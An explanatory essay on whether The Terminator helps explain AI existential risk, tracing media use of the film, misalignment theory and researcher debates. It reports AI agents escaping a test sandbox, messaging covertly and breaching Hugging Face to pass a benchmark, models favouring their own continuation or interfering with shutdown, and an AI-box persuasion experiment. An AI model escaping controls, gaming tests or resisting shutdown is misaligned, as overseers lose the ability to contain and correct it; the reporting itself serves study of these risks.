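# Is The Terminator a helpful or harmful comparison for explaining existential risk from AI?

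## What is the Terminator comparison and how did it become attached to AI risk?

The Terminator comparison likens existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), roughly the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, to the story of James Cameron's *Terminator* films. People who work on this risk mostly encounter the comparison when someone asks them about it. In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked fellow journalist Kelsey Piper whether the idea of AI getting out of control and threatening humanity was "for real". Piper answered, "I don't think AI risk looks much like Terminator." Piper added that stories about robots that loathe people and come for them with guns had damaged work on AI risk, because anyone with that picture in mind will find the subject ridiculous.

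The transcript survives in an essay by the pseudonymous writer skluug, who thought the honest answer was yes. Yglesias remembered Piper's reaction as "very negative". He took the same view as skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an April 2022 post on the newsletter Slow Boring.

Piper claims in reply that the danger does not resemble the film, and that people who think of the film will not take the danger seriously. Either claim could be true without the other. An accurate comparison could still make an audience laugh, and one that gets most of the details wrong could still persuade a legislator to read a briefing paper. Accuracy can be judged by comparing the scripts with what researchers have written. Judging the effect requires finding out what listeners do when they hear the comparison, which expertise about AI cannot establish.

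### The films and the danger

In *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI system called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. Survivors fight back, so Skynet sends an android back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born, and the resistance sends a soldier to protect her. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a more advanced android hunts the leader as a boy, while an older model that the resistance has reprogrammed protects him. He and his mother also try to prevent Skynet's creation. In the sequel's account, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it fires missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Three billion people die. Most of this happens off screen, as Yglesias points out, and the films mostly show Arnold Schwarzenegger's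 android fighting. "Like the Terminator" can therefore bring to mind either a computer network that turns on its makers or an android with a shotgun.

The danger that worries researchers is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone would qualify, but an earthquake that levels a city would not, because people can rebuild. The usual reason for treating such risks separately, given in the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics, is that they may harm all future generations as well as people now alive.

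Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI, gave the example of a social media feed in an interview with Fortson of the London *Times*. The company wants revenue, so it sets its software to maximize clicks, and the software promotes incendiary posts because they attract clicks, although nobody asked for it to make users angrier. Russell's older parallel is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold without thinking about his food or his family.

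Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes emotional and practical abilities. Software has long outperformed people at single tasks. Fortson describes a contest from the late 2010s in which an AI system competed with five experienced lawyers to find loopholes in contracts. The system found 94% of the offending passages in 26 seconds, and the lawyers found 85% in an average of 92 minutes, but the system could do nothing else. A superintelligence would have a similar lead at almost every task. Russell calls the result the "gorilla problem": gorillas have only as much of a future as humans allow them, and humans should not want to be in the same position with machines.

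Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world both want money and good health. By this reasoning, an AI system could resist being shut down without hating anyone, because it could not reach its goal once it was off.

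In its simplest form, the worry is that developers build a system far more capable than themselves, with goals that differ from the ones they meant to give it. Whatever those goals are, the system can better achieve them by gathering resources and preventing anyone from stopping it. If it succeeds, people lose control permanently. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the task of avoiding this the control problem. People disagree about whether Skynet is a fair picture of it, partly because in the scripts Skynet attacks to protect itself, not out of hatred.

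### From Cambridge to the courtroom

People use the film in three ways when they talk about AI. Some cite it as a warning that something similar could happen and that we should act now. Editors illustrate articles with its red-eyed metal skull because readers understand the reference immediately. Sceptics use it to dismiss the warning, arguing that a fear that sounds like a film probably came from one. The same picture can serve all three purposes, and the person who chooses it can't control how a reader interprets it.

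In November 2012, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer royal Martin Rees and the software engineer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn proposed a new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. According to CSER, they wanted to examine "extinction-level" risks from biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. The press focused on AI. Fox News announced a centre for "Terminator studies", where scientists would study the threat from robots, although three of the four subjects it listed were climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. The label soon appeared in India, in Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), which drew on the *Daily Mail*, and in Manchester, in The Mancunion's *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research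 centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said that the academics planned, "believe it or not", to study a robot takeover, "Terminator style".

*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, gathered some of the coverage. A reader went through sixteen stories and found that eight carried a picture from the *Terminator* films and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only *New Scientist* had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference to Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These proportions are rough, because the sample is small and was chosen for the post from a news search that had returned 119 sources. Rees wrote a short, sober piece for the *Guardian* that contained no science fiction, but it ran under a heading that mentioned the Terminator.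 The American radio programme *Morning Edition* gave the subject about thirty seconds, including a clip of "Hasta la vista, baby."

The founders had wanted publicity, but they had not chosen the picture that came with it. In the same discussion, a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a sister centre, described the week as a deliberate and well-organised media campaign, and was pleased that the term "existential risk" was getting out at all. The original poster guessed that the number of people who had ever heard the term must have doubled a few times in a day.

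Practical Ethics suggested at the time that editors liked the contrast between staid old Cambridge and killer machines. Editors also illustrate ideas with images everyone recognizes, even when researchers have clearly explained that the real threat is different. Outlets then copy one another, adding a little more distortion each time. Journalists get their own idea of the subject from the resulting pictures, which shapes the next round of stories. This is one blogger's reasoning, not a study of newsrooms, but it fits the way "Terminator studies" spread from paper to paper within days.

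Some readers at the time saw that the label covered two different things. One commenter on LessWrong begged journalists who must have a Hollywood reference to at least distinguish the humanoid killer robot, which the commenter thought "wholly implausible", from the "not completely far-fetched" case in which a Skynet launches every nuclear weapon. Yglesias made the same distinction a decade later. Others just enjoyed the joke. The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an open letter from an English professor who studies superheroes, congratulated the centre on looking even sillier than the professor, since "it's you, not me, taking James Cameron's robot holocaust seriously". The teasing is affectionate, but it depends on the reader agreeing that people who worry about AI are worrying about a film.

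The American military gave the word a further meaning. On 21 January 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took questions at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He said that engineers could already build vehicles that steer themselves by land, sea and air, and that this raised what he called the "terminator conundrum" of what happens when such a machine "can inflict mortal harm and is empowered by artificial intelligence", and how anyone would know with certainty what it was going to do. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), Selva argued that existing smart munitions are robotic but not intelligent, because engineers write in advance the exact signal that sets them off. He would let a weapon learn for itself what a target looks like and then find one, but a human had to make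 the decision to strike.

Selva was warning about weapons, which are built to kill, not about superintelligence or extinction. Both problems raise the worry that owners cannot predict how their machines will behave, which may be why the phrase moved so easily from one to the other. Images from the films often accompany such coverage, and Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016) ran under a still of the robot army from *Terminator 3*. By August the Defense Department's own news service was also making the comparison, when Garamone (2016) began a report on another of Selva's talks by saying that the idea behind the films "isn't so far-fetched".

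By then researchers were tired of seeing Terminator pictures on articles about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that people on every side of the argument were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article (skluug reproduces the exchange). Around the time *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, Russell told Fortson that journalists got no interview until they had promised "not to put a Terminator on it". Fortson found this a little hypocritical. Two years earlier Russell had helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down students and politicians, and Russell describes autonomous weapons as "much more dangerous than nuclear weapons". The two positions are consistent, because Russell regards killer drones as a present danger and superintelligence as a separate, later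 one, and a picture of an armed robot on an article about superintelligence confuses the two. The rule had limited success. Fortson notes that the same newspaper had just illustrated its review of Russell's book with a Terminator.

The researchers feared that the picture would make the risk easier for sceptics to dismiss, and some sceptics did use it that way. Yglesias quotes a BBC article that compares the *Terminator* films to *Jaws*, because both encourage fears, of AI and of sharks, that do not match the science. "The reality is, that's not going to happen," Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook's AI laboratory, told the BBC. The article's other experts pointed out that software which plays board games or recognises faces is a long way from a general intelligence. That was a fair point about the software of the day, but it left open what a general intelligence would do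 if someone built one, and the film is not evidence either way on that question.

Elon Musk has never seemed to mind the comparison. In 2014, explaining on CNBC why he had put money into AI companies, he said that there had been "movies about this, you know, like Terminator", and that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good. *Fortune* (2017) recalled the remark when Musk wrote that the aim was to avoid AI "becoming other". Musk didn't name a film in that message, but *Fortune* explained that "other" meant something like Skynet.

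On 28 April 2026, Musk used the comparison while testifying in federal court. He had helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was suing it, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission for profit. "We don't want to have a Terminator outcome," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026). He hoped for a *Star Trek* outcome instead. TechRadar's headline quotes another version of the warning, *'The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation'*. Musk used the film as shorthand for the danger that AI "could kill us all", but the jury had reason to discount the warning because he owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI attributed the lawsuit to jealousy. SFist (2026) describes Musk as keen for the jurors to learn that AI might kill everyone, and reports that the judge said of them, "They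 got it. It's enough." Stuart Russell was among the witnesses still to testify.

### July 2026 and "Skynet Day"

Three months later, OpenAI was in the news for an incident closer to the films than anything Musk had described in court. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the internet. It called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

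OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published on 26 August, describes many agents running on several models, whereas press reports tend to describe a single rogue agent. One internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, drove most of the activity. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to do so. Its models had failed every earlier attempt at 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They found unauthorised ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and accessed its systems to get them. They obtained some private data and credentials for those systems. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

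This incident shows two of the ideas set out above on a small scale. The agents were misaligned, because OpenAI wanted to measure their skill and they pursued a pass mark instead. OpenAI compares this with a well-known older case in which an AI player in a boat-racing game learned to circle, collecting the same targets, and never finished the race. The agents also showed something like instrumental convergence when some drifted away from their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. The incident involved no superintelligence and did not threaten humanity's survival. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, the agents got in one another's way, and a few declined to take part, noting in their written reasoning that the activity was clearly unethical. OpenAI nonetheless called it a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents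 can now get round technical controls and do dangerous things that no human directed.

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face mentioned the film when it first disclosed the break-in, but readers did. "Literally the plot of terminator 2," one wrote beneath Hugging Face's announcement, and another replied that it was really *Terminator 3*. On 26 July, Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported in an Associated Press story, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, that "Skynet Day" was the new shorthand for 22 July 2026. The agents had broken into Hugging Face more than a week before that date, and OpenAI had admitted its role on the 21st, so the name marks the day people absorbed the news. It is hard to find anyone who used the name apart from the Associated Press and the outlets that carried its story, such as *Fortune*, which printed it under the title *James Cameron tried to warn us*.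 "Skynet Day" looks more like a journalist's coinage than a phrase the public had taken up, so it is weak evidence that most people saw the incident through the film.

The article switches between the different uses of the film. Kellman and Bahr first say that Cameron did warn everybody, but later concede that he was probably not issuing a warning, and repeat the legend that *The Terminator* began with a fever dream. They reassure readers that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". They also return to Selva's conundrum and mention the Israeli military's use of AI to suggest targets in its recent wars, so the same article covers both agents that slipped out of their developers' control and systems that an army operates on purpose. In a 2023 interview that they quote, Cameron considered "the weaponization of AI" to be the biggest danger. Selva was also talking about weapons, whereas the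 agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

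## How closely does Skynet match the danger researchers describe?

Researchers disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe, so the answer depends partly on which account the film is compared with. In the older of the two best-known accounts, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom popularized, a single system improves so fast that it overpowers everyone before they can react. In the other, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published in 2019, people hand more and more of the world's work to many AI systems and gradually lose control of them. Skynet has much in common with the first account and, less obviously, something in common with the second.

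### One fast system or many slow ones

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in a very short time. *Terminator 2* shows something similar. The reprogrammed android explains that Skynet "begins to learn at a geometric rate", and it becomes self-aware only 25 days after going online. skluug considers the film "a fairly faithful depiction" of this scenario, apart from superintelligence, because one system quickly becomes able to endanger humanity and has practical reasons to do so.

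But setting superintelligence aside leaves out much of the danger. Yudkowsky worries about speed because it would make the system far more intelligent than the people trying to control it, and Skynet never becomes that intelligent. Kyle Reese, a resistance soldier in the first film, calls it "a new order of intelligence", but any Cold War general would have recognised its plan: fire the missiles, let the enemy fire back, and send troops after the survivors.

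Yudkowsky's own view has also changed. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), an interview transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, he said that ten years earlier the worry would have centred much more on AI improving itself. Since then, the game-playing program AlphaZero had become superhuman at its games without understanding or redesigning itself. An AI might therefore become dangerous before it had ever rewritten its own code, so Skynet's runaway learning is less essential to the theory than it once was.

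Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins by rejecting the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The essay then describes two failures that Christiano thinks are more likely. The first comes from measurement. Machine learning can search a huge number of strategies for one that scores well, so it favours goals that can be scored. It is easier to count reported crimes than to prevent crime. A police force that leaves its decisions to AI and aims for fewer complaints may end up suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. The same problem arises in companies, which use profit as a measure of value to customers, and in legislatures, where seeming to deal with a problem replaces dealing with it. People notice and fix the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes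 too complicated for them to fix, and they lose control without being able to say when it happened. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and neither film contains anything like it.

Christiano's other scenario comes much closer to Skynet. Training keeps whatever behaviour performs well, and an AI system that wanted influence for its own purposes would perform well in order to gain it. Its developers could not tell it from an honest system by its results. Such systems would stay useful and look harmless until so much depended on AI that people could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, after which the systems would have more to gain from grabbing influence than from cooperating. Or there might be no visible disaster. Military leaders "might issue an order and find it is ignored", panic, and discover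 that their emergency response runs into the same problem.

The backstory of *Terminator 2* follows a similar path. Cyberdyne, the company behind Skynet, supplies computers that fly stealth bombers "with a perfect operational record". Congress funds Skynet, the military takes human decisions out of strategic defence, and by the time the operators panic it is too late. Nobody in the film suggests that the good record was a trick, but it creates the trust that makes the disaster possible. Reese describes Skynet as "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why such trust would be hard to withdraw. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the system could stop them from changing course. The main difference is that in the film only the armed forces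 seem to rely on Skynet. Christiano also accepts that a faster takeoff would make the future "look more like the caricature", because AI would have less time to spread through the economy first.

The journalist Dylan Matthews took the opposite lesson from the essay in a Vox article titled *AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier.* skluug found two mistakes in the article. Matthews wrote as if people had built Skynet to slaughter people, but in the films they build it to defend a country. Matthews also took "influence" to mean persuasion, the way a founder influences investors, so in the article the second scenario ended with machines giving advice that some people still followed. When a commenter pointed this out, Christiano agreed that Vox had misread the essay and named "controls the military" as a central example of influence. Christiano added that Vox had done better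 with the first scenario and that "Part II really is more like Terminator", but could not tell whether the misreading had led to the article's theme or resulted from it. Matthews thanked skluug for the corrections and admitted to not having seen the film for a while. The Vox title therefore fits Christiano's first scenario but not the second.

| Feature | The films | Fast takeoff by one system | *What failure looks like* |
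|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat; in the sequel they try to shut it down | People stand in the way of the system's goal, whatever that is | Systems chase flawed measures, or seek influence |
| Speed of the change | 25 days from activation to self-awareness | Very short | Probably years, perhaps with a sudden breakdown at the end |
| Human dependence | Total in strategic defence | Little needed; it could happen inside one laboratory | Companies, police, government and armies all rely on AI |
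| Attempt to switch it off | Operators try openly, and Skynet retaliates | The system foresees the attempt and avoids provoking it | The attempt relies on systems that have the same fault |
| Means of attack | Nuclear missiles, then hunting machines | Unknown, possibly something people have not imagined | Cascading failures, seized resources, ignored orders, or no open attack |
| Humanoid robots | On screen most of the time | Not needed | Not needed, though AI may control armies |
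| Time travel | Drives the plot | None | None |
| How clever the machine is | Very, according to the dialogue; not in what it does | Far beyond any human | Together, the systems outthink their overseers |
| Can humans win? | Yes, the resistance is winning | Not once the system is far ahead | Not once they depend on AI too heavily to recover |

### Why Skynet attacks

Critics of the comparison complain most often about motive. On *The Weeds*, Piper objected that the robots in such films hate people, and Sam Harris made a similar point to Yudkowsky in the 2018 interview. According to MIRI's transcript, Harris wanted to dismiss a "cartoon fear" in which AIs become "spontaneously malicious" and "armies of malicious robots attack us". He allowed that some path might lead to such armies, but said the real concern was that a system's goals would not match our own. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that "everything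 here is supposed to be cause and effect" and that no sensible person on their side of the argument thought computer chips would defy the laws of physics and suddenly want to hurt people for its own sake.

The scripts of the first two films explain Skynet's attack as self-defence, not hatred of people. In the first, Reese says that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond". In the second, the android says of Skynet's operators, "In a panic, they try to pull the plug," and Sarah Connor, the mother of the resistance leader, replies, "Skynet fights back." skluug, who compares these passages with the Harris interview, suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine likens humanity to a plague in an impassioned speech.

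The two speeches differ, as Yglesias noticed in Slow Boring. In the first film, nobody has yet done anything to Skynet when it attacks. Yglesias supposes that its makers told it to eliminate threats and it applied the order to everyone, in which case they made King Midas's mistake on a larger scale. In the second film, people are a threat to Skynet because they want to turn it off. Neither script specifies Skynet's ultimate goal. If it resists being turned off because that would keep it from achieving some other goal, the story illustrates instrumental convergence, as skluug argues. If it simply wants to live, it has a survival instinct, which the theory does not require AI to have.

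Earlier in the same conversation, Harris and Yudkowsky had described the motive Skynet has in the sequel. Harris pointed out that an AI trying to cure Alzheimer's disease could not succeed if people turned it off. Yudkowsky quoted Russell: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." They were right that AI would not need to hate anyone, but this is also true of Skynet in the scripts.

A more serious challenge is that a real AI would have no reason to defend itself. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They used Skynet and HAL as examples of what they saw as a rule of science fiction, that any sufficiently clever computer will do whatever it must to survive, probably including taking over. In their view, the rule confuses intelligence with the drive to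 dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain dominance and leave offspring, but it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Orangutans, for example, are among the cleverest animals, yet the females do not seek dominance. Animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI never went through, so AI can serve whatever goals people set for it. Zador and LeCun did expect armies to turn AI into weapons and many workers to lose their jobs, and they thought that worrying about Skynet distracted people from those dangers.

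Russell replied in an online thread, which a LessWrong post reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small probability p that a human will switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Its chance of delivering the coffee is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the better choice whenever p is above zero, even though the robot was not given hatred, a desire for power or an instinct to survive.

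Zador objected that attacking people is risky. To add this risk to Russell's example, suppose pressing the button provokes other humans, who stop the robot with probability c. Pressing then gives the robot a 1 − c chance of success, so it should press only if c is less than p. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could ignore retaliation, but it could also protect its off switch with a force field and leave everyone alive. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes researchers are trying to avoid.

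LeCun preferred to change the robot's goal. He argued that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, like a carmaker leaving out the brakes. If the safeguards failed, the designers could add new ones, and a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing power. Russell thought that companies were already leaving out safeguards. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

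Russell's example refutes the idea that only evolution can produce a machine that resists its off switch, but it does not show that real AI systems will care about only one thing. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) focuses on this gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Power would help an agent reach most goals, Thorstad argues, but it does not follow that most agents will pursue power, let alone permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank even with no risk of punishment, because Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, a machine's goals could be slightly wrong without being wrong enough to make it willing to disempower humanity. To show how well current AI already understands such moral limits, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and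 asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence about what the model understands, but weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do when its goal conflicts with a moral scruple.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited form of the thesis that they will. Tarsney finds that an agent with randomly chosen final goals would, more often than not, have reason to seek power, in several formal senses of "power". But in many situations no one can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants, so the result often predicts little. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Skynet, which controls the American nuclear arsenal, is closer to that position than a coffee robot or a chatbot, so the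 theory applies better to it.

Experiments with real models give mixed results. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models the same decision twice. In one version, the model was the system in use and had to decide whether a somewhat better system should replace it. In the other, it was the proposed replacement. The test scores were the same both times, so a consistent judge would have given the same answer. Thirteen of the models favoured themselves in both roles in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. Many invented drawbacks to switching when they were the system in use and dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the newcomer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in only 3.5% of scenarios, which shows that a capable model need not behave this way. The experiment cannot fully separate self-preservation from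 role-play, because a model told that it is the newcomer may argue for the newcomer only because it was given that role.

Shutdown tests raise the same doubt. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites experiments in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task, but warns that choosing to keep running does not prove a model has a motive to survive. Migliarini and colleagues note that critics have attributed one earlier result of this kind to conflicting instructions.

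In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case from ordinary work. According to a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a model working as a researcher's assistant read in a workplace chat that an update would shut down its running copy. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea, wrote handover notes and warned the researcher about the interruption. It also asked for a missing access key and, once it had the key, moved itself to the new setup. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not class this as misalignment, but said that a model preparing for its own shutdown could make other kinds of misalignment more serious. Like Skynet in *Terminator 2*, the model learned that people were about to turn it off. It arranged to continue elsewhere, but it warned the researcher about the interruption and did not attack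 anyone.

### Which differences would mislead someone about what to do?

Some of the film's inaccuracies, such as time travel, are harmless because they would not lead a legislator to write a worse law. skluug points out that people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* are asking about machines that exterminate humanity, not about time-travelling cyborgs. Other differences could lead people to look for the danger in the wrong place or wait for the wrong event. Several readers raised these when skluug posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on existential risk.

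One reader complained that the film presents androids as the danger. Another explained that people say "not like Terminator" to convey that the risk comes from intelligence itself, because the average person confuses AI with robotics. An article in *The Conversation*, quoted in the LessWrong post *AI risk summary published in “The Conversation”*, argued that Schwarzenegger's character has strength, armour and implacability but lacks "extreme intelligence", the one trait that ought to worry us. Someone who took the android as the model for the danger would watch robot factories and ignore a program running in a data centre.

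The android is also a poor weapon. In *Domination*, the writer Matthew Butterick asks why a machine would build mechanical soldiers when simpler methods would use fewer resources. Filmmakers choose the version of AI that looks best on screen, which makes it an unlikely one, and Butterick calls this error the "Skynet fallacy". Butterick began the essay in response to a US congressman who had defended light regulation by saying that AI's possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots". The congressman could be right about the robots, but that would not justify light regulation, since software can do harm without a body. Butterick gives the example of a system that picks targets for a human who controls the weapon.

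skluug accepted that robots are too prominent in the film, and that a takeover by humanoids is a particularly unlikely one. But every specific route to a takeover is unlikely, and a speaker who insists on another one will end up arguing about whether that technology is possible. Humanoid robots at least give people something to picture, whereas a flat "no" may leave them with nothing. This is a fair reply to the charge that the picture is implausible. It does less to answer the worry about where people will look for danger, which needs a second sentence separating Skynet from its androids. Denying that robots have any part in the danger would also be a mistake. Christiano counts control of the military as a central example of influence, and by the time AI could seize that control many of the weapons might be robotic.

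Several readers objected more strongly to the war. In the film, survivors organise, fight the machines and start to win. One reader wrote that there would be no war against a superintelligence because humans would lose at once. Another complained that the films spend hours showing people beating robots and only minutes on the problem that made the robots dangerous. Someone who believes in the war may think that humanity will get a second chance after the disaster, but in the theory all the useful work comes before it. Yudkowsky told Harris that the fear was that building AI safely might take two years longer than building it carelessly, not that it was impossible, and that nothing would protect people from the careless version in the meantime.

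skluug concedes that the fight between humans and machines in the films is roughly fair, and that the machines never do anything especially clever, such as inventing a technology that people cannot match. There would be no film if the humans had no chance. But a critic who makes this objection should then call the real risk "worse than Terminator", not unlike it. As a reply to anyone who finds the comparison alarmist, this works well. It does not remove the problem, because a story that understates the danger can still give bad advice about it. "Worse" also fits a superintelligent Skynet better than it fits Christiano's first scenario, in which people get richer for a while and argue about whether anything is wrong.

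The film gives a misleading idea of warning signs too. Skynet's operators notice a problem, try to shut it down and learn at once that it will resist. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had told Harris that if an AI misbehaved, he would unplug it or shoot it with a shotgun. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky replied that Tyson should imagine being the one in the box, smarter than the person outside with the gun. A prisoner in that position would work out what the person outside wanted to hear instead of making threats. Yudkowsky once tested the idea in text chats, playing an AI that wanted a human gatekeeper to let it out. Two gatekeepers had been sure they would refuse, and Yudkowsky had offered them $10 and $20 to hold firm, but both let it out within a session. Nobody has published what was said, and two volunteers from a mailing list prove little about a laboratory with proper security.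 Still, the chats show why someone waiting for an open rebellion, as in *Terminator 2*, might wait too long.

How misleading the film's winnable war is depends on whether one accepts that AI could become so capable. LeCun told Russell that even the most intelligent machine would be open to physical attack, since a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. If that is right, people could fight back, and the film would be too pessimistic about war breaking out but about right on how it ends. In a discussion of the 2019 essay, Christiano expected failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity in open battle, because there are easier ways to fail. But Christiano worried that stressing this could lead people to mistake unity and stability for a solution, when they would only delay the failure. Stressing a robot army could also mislead people, because they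 would be in trouble whether or not a literal army existed.

Finally, Skynet is a military system, and keeping AI away from nuclear weapons would have stopped it, at least in the form the film gives it. That would not stop Russell's coffee robot or Harris's Alzheimer's researcher, which are not military, and Christiano's systems gain influence mainly by being useful to companies and governments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a commercial developer's own tests. A reader of skluug's essay objected that AI could also cause a catastrophe through mass surveillance, or through the strain of reorganising the world economy around it. skluug agreed that the essay should have said it was only about existential risk from misaligned AI.

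Yglesias, by contrast, thinks the military setting is one of the most accurate things about the films. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but *Terminator 3* reveals that this only delayed it. Yglesias argues in Slow Boring that this is realistic because the American armed forces compete with those of Russia and China, so someone would restart the research, and a ban in one country would pass the lead to another. He concludes that the only way out is to learn how to build a safe superintelligence. That conclusion also assumes that rival governments could not agree on limits and verify compliance, and the films provide no evidence for or against this.

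## What is the case for saying "yes, like Terminator"?

A year after Piper appeared on *The Weeds*, *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022) offered a different answer to Yglesias's question. It begins "Yes. That is for real." In this answer, skluug drops the time travel, says that people who work on AI risk worry about Skynet, and adds that "right now hardly anyone cares". skluug claimed no relevant expertise and did not know whether this answer was better overall than Piper's, but said it was more honest and accurate.

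The essay appeared on 8 March 2022. In response to objections from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug posted a follow-up on 12 March that withdrew one claim, narrowed another and explained which audience the first post was meant for.

### The argument

The core of the essay is short:

1. People may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves.
2. That AI may not share their goals.
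3. The *Terminator* films take their plot from these two claims, and the serious worry about AI starts from the same two.
4. So the honest answer to "is it like that?" is mostly yes.

The word "may" makes the first two claims easy to accept. skluug considers them obviously plausible and thinks this is why so many popular stories are about rogue AI. Details, such as why an AI would turn on people, can wait until the listener wants them.

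The last step needs more support than skluug gives it. *Jaws* and a lifeguard's warning sign both assume that sharks sometimes bite swimmers, but a tourist who asks whether the beach is like *Jaws* should usually be told "no", because the film makes attacks look far too common. Similarly, two people could accept the first three claims but answer differently if one puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and the other thinks it negligible. "Mostly yes" is the right answer for a speaker who already believes the danger is considerable, and skluug was writing for such speakers, who worried about extinction but still said no.

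The argument also doesn't show that anyone needs the film. *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, makes nearly the same two claims in everyday words: many experts expect AIs far smarter than people soon, and there is a good chance that nobody will be able to control them. skluug gives four further reasons why speakers should accept the comparison, beyond its being fair, and each has run into problems.

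### Honesty

skluug suspected that most people who reject the comparison are not thinking about the script at all. They notice that the film seems silly, they don't want AI risk to seem silly, and so they say that the two are different. skluug called this "fundamentally dishonest". In a good-faith discussion, a speaker should care first about whether a statement is true, and only then about its effect on the audience. skluug did not accuse anyone of deliberate deception, only of motivated reasoning.

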